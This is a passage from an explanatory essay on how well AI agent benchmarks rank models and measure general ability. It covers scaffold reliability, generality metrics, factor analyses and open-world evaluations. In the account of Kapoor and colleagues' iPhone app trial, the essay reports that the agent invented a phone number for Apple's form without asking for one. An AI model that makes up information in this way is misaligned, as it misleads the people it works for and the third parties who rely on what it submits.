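(*V*_model + *V*_sample / *n*) / (*V*_model + *V*_sample / *n* + *V*_scaffold + *V*_error / *n*).

*V*_sample counts as agreement here because both scaffolds face the same samples. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online-Mind2Web estimate has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so its ranking might carry over to another scaffold moderately well or hardly at all.

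Some of the other estimates rest on little direct evidence. SWE-bench Verified Mini had 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 pairings, so just two models ran in both. On USACO, a set of competition programming problems, only one did. The airline data include the scaffold whose prompt contained test samples, and probably the general agent's ungraded conversations. Either fault could be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold.

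*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) found that scaffolds mattered much less on the full SWE-bench Verified. Across 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. The SWE-bench variances imply an inter-scaffold reliability of about 0.94, whereas Hardy and colleagues put it at about 0.50 for the smaller version of the benchmark.

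The difference may come partly from the choice of models. Bulut used a leaderboard with runs from October 2023 to September 2026, and a weak and a strong model keep their order more easily than two models of similar ability do. In the earlier worked example, cutting *V*_model from 1 to 0.25 would lower the reliability of the ten-domain test from 0.83 to 0.56, with no change to the test. His shares are also imprecise, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%.

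### Benchmarks as random draws

The projected 0.75 assumes that the nine benchmarks are random draws from a population of similar ones, but Kapoor and colleagues chose them deliberately, and the benchmarks cover only four domains. If a model that is good at one web benchmark tends to be good at the others, the nine benchmarks provide less information than nine independent draws would. In the extreme case, where a model's particular strengths are the same on every benchmark in a domain, the reliability of 0.73 calculated above for 14 samples per benchmark would fall to about 0.65.

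Some benchmarks are also more informative than others. Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out one benchmark at a time, and removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the reliability most. Much of the ranking's precision thus depends on this one benchmark, which tests reproducing scientific papers and has had grading errors. A tenth benchmark on which all the models score about the same would add less than the formula predicts.

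With few benchmarks, even the estimate of reliability can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to safety tests with four scaffolds and four benchmarks and found a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. It projected a reliability of only 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, because models' safety scores depended heavily on the benchmark.

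### A stable order, unstable scores and new domains

A leaderboard can rank models correctly and still estimate their success rates poorly. The difficulty of the chosen benchmarks cancels out in a ranking, but it affects a claim such as "this model completes 70% of office jobs". The fitted variance in difficulty between benchmarks is about 6.0, ten times the variance between models, so choosing different benchmarks could change every score substantially. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with score reliability close to zero on several.

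*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found the same contrast when it used small sets of samples to predict full results on eight benchmarks. When the scaffolds changed, the predicted order of the agents stayed accurate but the predicted scores became less accurate. The paper recommends testing new agents only on samples that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. This needs 44% to 70% fewer samples and ranks agents well, but leaving out the easy and hard samples makes the raw score even less useful as a success rate.

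Some evidence suggests that the pooled ranking carries over to other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared it with results on four benchmarks they had not used: BFCL v4, which tests tool calling, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-Bench. For the last two, they removed the related benchmark from their data before making the comparison. The average agreement was 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of the nine scores, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the advantage over the plain average was not clearly larger than chance in any of the four.

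Tool calling, command-line work, software repair and customer service are also tasks developers train agents to do. If developers have prepared for every benchmark in a collection, the ranking may reliably show who prepared best. For a claim about unfamiliar work, *D* should count only domains the developers had not prepared for, which could be zero on a leaderboard of public benchmarks.

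## Whether an average over domains measures general ability

A leaderboard with enough domains and samples can estimate an agent's average score precisely, but very different agents can have the same average. Suppose one agent scores 60% in each of four domains (programming, web use, customer service and bookkeeping), and another scores 95%, 95%, 45% and 5%. Both average 60%, and more testing in those domains would not separate their averages.

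### Mean, minimum and evenness

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Uneven | 95, 95, 45, 5 | 60 | 5 | 38 |

The mean is the right figure for a company that will send the agent equal numbers of jobs from each domain and loses the same amount from every failure. Either agent would complete 60% of that work. But some jobs need skills from several domains. If a job needs all four and successes are independent, the even agent will finish it 13% of the time (0.6⁴) and the uneven agent 2% of the time. If it needs only programming and web use, the even agent will finish it 36% of the time and the uneven agent 90%.

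The minimum score reflects the uneven agent's weakness in bookkeeping but not its strengths, so an agent that scored 6% in every domain would rank higher. The standard deviation measures how even the scores are, but it is zero for an agent that fails everything, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how much the agent can do.

The mean also depends on how the designer divides the work into domains. If the designer splits programming into three domains and the uneven agent scores 95% in each, its mean rises to 72%. If the designer instead merges programming and web use into one domain, its mean falls to 48%. The even agent stays at 60% in both cases, so the designer's choice of domains determines which agent ranks first.

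Adding easy problems has a similar effect. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, imagine an agent that reaches its goal in half of 100 navigation trials. If testers add 1,000 trials with the goal directly in front of the agent and it passes them all, its score rises to 95% although it navigates no better than before. They also compared real agents on 99 simple tasks from a competition based on animal cognition tests. Two agents had similar success rates, but one did well whenever the reward was large and close, while the other's failures followed no clear pattern. The first would be easier to use safely because its owner would know when to expect failure.

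### Capability and generality as separate measures

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, object to measuring generality by how evenly an agent scores across tasks. In their example, two agents each take six four-question tasks, and both average 62.5%. The tasks differ in difficulty, and the questions also fall into four subject areas. The first agent gets something right in every task but fails every question in one subject area, including the easy ones. The second looks less general because it fails two tasks completely, yet it solves the easy questions in every area and fails the hard ones.

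They therefore call an agent fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Their measures are

capability *Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

spread *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − *Ψ*²)

generality = 1 / *S*.

An agent's capability is the area under the curve of its success against difficulty. Its spread is zero if it solves every problem up to some difficulty and none that are harder, and grows when it solves some hard problems while failing easier ones.

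For the two agents in the table, suppose that the problems in each domain are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, and that each agent solves everything in a domain up to a limit. The even agent's limit is 6 in every domain, while the uneven agent's limits are 9.5, 9.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Both have a capability of 6. Under these assumptions, the spread is the standard deviation of an agent's limits, so the metric agrees with the table. The even agent has a spread of 0 and infinite generality. The uneven agent has a spread of √(50.25 − 36), or about 3.8, and a generality of 0.26.

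If the even agent instead solves a random 60% of problems at every difficulty, its domain scores and capability stay the same, but its spread becomes √(60 − 36), or 4.9, and its generality falls to 0.20. By this measure it is less general than the uneven agent, and a user couldn't rely on it even for easy jobs. Domain scores alone would not reveal this. However, a specialist that solves everything in 60% of domains and nothing in the rest would get the same generality score, because it has the same flat curve, so a buyer would still need the separate domain scores.

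Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to results from 48 people and 12 computer programs on puzzles where the solver finds the missing letter in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they could solve difficult series based on such progressions but failed simple series that followed other patterns.

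The metric needs a difficulty scale, and the choice of scale affects the result. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the program ranked most general differed between two reasonable measures of difficulty. Agents' tasks are even harder to put on one scale, because there is no agreed way to tell whether rebooking a flight is harder than repairing a program. Designers could measure a problem's difficulty by the share of other agents that fail it, but an agent's generality would then depend on which other agents they included.

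### Who chooses the contents

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite collection of tests can stand for general ability. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. GLUE's designers began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing problems and awkward formats. The remaining eight or nine tests were all in English and weren't based on any particular theory of language understanding. About 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Its pictures of weddings would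 have looked very different if the designers had searched in Hindi.

Such choices involve value judgements, and so does the way a benchmark combines its results. In an equal-weight average, a percentage point in bookkeeping counts as much as one in web use. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat.

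A finite sample can support a wider claim, so the argument goes too far if it rules this out. A poll of 1,000 people can describe the views of millions if the pollster has defined the population and sampled it at random. Designers of general benchmarks seldom do either, so the objection is much stronger against how they choose tasks than against sampling itself. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as audits and error analysis.

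### Scores that rise together

The choice of tests matters less when models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, because a different set of tests would then rank them in a similar order. This is largely true of today's models. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, rising to 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and falling to 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

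The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to put models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which lets them compare models never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

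Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, but the formula explains an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The index would give the two agents with an average of 60% the same capability if the four domains were benchmarks of equal difficulty and steepness. The best fit for each agent would be a prediction of 60% on every benchmark. The agents would differ only in their prediction errors, which would be zero for the even agent and as large as 55 points for the uneven one. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering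 and cybersecurity.

To test whether one number is enough, researchers can use factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many scores by a few underlying variables, or the closely related principal component analysis. The first variable usually accounts for most of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put its share at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to two further factors above chance. These shares depend on the method, the models and the tests.

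Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which test agentic or paid professional work, including Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. When Zhu predicted scores on each work benchmark from the other 11 benchmarks, a plain average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. That advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods, so the evidence that three factors add anything is modest.

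### Why the pattern could break

Some of the correlation exists because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI notes that models released many years apart will rank in the same order on nearly any benchmark. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true drop could be zero.

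Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is often a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. A buyer usually chooses between large models released within a few months of each other, so differences in age and size matter less.

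Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why models' scores rise together. Models may have one deep ability that improves all their work, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want all of them.

The second explanation can account for even a perfect correlation. Suppose three developers divide their training budgets equally among the four domains, and their models score 40%, 60% and 80% in every domain. The scores in any two domains will correlate perfectly, even if practice in one domain doesn't improve scores in the others. A fourth developer could produce something like the uneven agent by spending its whole budget on programming and web use. The first three models' scores would not have predicted that agent's failure in bookkeeping.

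Evidence from training supports the second explanation, at least for small models. In the experiments described earlier, training in one environment raised scores there far more than it changed them elsewhere. The evidence for larger models is weaker. Epoch AI found a main component that explained about half of the variation in its data, and a second one that it named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on Claudiness were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. This second component was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on agentic programming.

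Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when specialised reasoning models appeared. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is at most a hint that new training methods can weaken the correlation.

Correlations also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares, because if all models score zero on some kind of work, there are no differences for a factor to explain. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed the general factor across 156 models, then gave ten leading models simple tests that psychologists use with people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening any already known to be empty. With a record of past moves, people scored about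 0.98 out of 1. Several models given the same kind of record scored close to zero on the harder image version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when it also received the information as text. The standard benchmarks had not exposed this gap, though newer models may have closed it.

A factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one agent is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a strong general factor can still contain a few extreme specialists. Adding many copies of one specialist to the data could change the factor.

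### A few long jobs, closely read

Another approach avoids averaging. In the method mentioned earlier, which Kapoor and colleagues call "open-world evaluations", an agent attempts one or a few long jobs, usually on real websites and services. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers judge the attempt mainly by reading the logs. Kapoor and colleagues treat these features as matters of degree, so an evaluation need not have all of them.

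The method is meant to complement benchmarks, which can understate what agents can do as well as overstate it. For example, an agent that could do a job might fail because a website requires it to prove it is human. Testers can step in by hand when there is only one sample, which isn't practical with hundreds. A long job also tends to require several kinds of work, so an average can't hide a serious weakness in any of them.

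Kapoor and colleagues chose an easy iPhone app to build for their first trial because they were more interested in Apple's submission process than in programming. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

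People intervened five times. The intervention over the mislaid credentials was avoidable, and the other four were because of Apple's rules or a software crash. Building and submitting the app cost only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total. Partway through Apple's review, the agent changed how it checked on the review without being asked, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

According to the logs, the agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had formatting errors. A grader that checked only whether Apple had published the app would have recorded a complete success.

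Kapoor and colleagues list seven limits of this method:

- Other researchers can't easily reproduce a run.
- The results can't rank agents, because one agent may vary more between runs than two agents differ from each other.
- One success under good conditions doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.
- Judging the work takes expertise and a lot of time.
- Even a careful reading of the logs may miss something important.
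- Human help can make it unclear how much the agent did by itself.
- The internet changes, so an agent that repeats the job next year may find information that wasn't there before.

The objection from Raji and colleagues also applies, because someone has to choose the job. Publishing an app involves several kinds of work, but it provides little evidence about an agent's ability to do legal research or bookkeeping.

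### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Mean over domains | Expected success on work divided among those domains in the same proportions |
| Separate domain scores | Suitability for a job that depends on particular domains |
| Capability and spread | How hard the problems can be before the agent fails, and how sharply success falls off |
| Common factor or Epoch's index | Approximate order of models trained in broadly similar ways |
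| Open-world evaluation | The agent can do this job at least once, and what went wrong along the way |

Each claim, even one based on a very reliable ranking, is limited to the kinds of work and models in the evidence. Hardy and colleagues note that a ranking that carries over to new tasks like those in a benchmark may not represent all real-world uses.

A company could use Epoch's index to choose a few candidates, then reject any with a poor score in a domain it needs. That would rule out the uneven agent if the work included bookkeeping. The company could then try the remaining agents more than once on a long job of its own. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could have cut the cost of their trial by a factor of ten. At about $100 per attempt, $1,000 would pay for ten attempts and give a rough success rate for that job.
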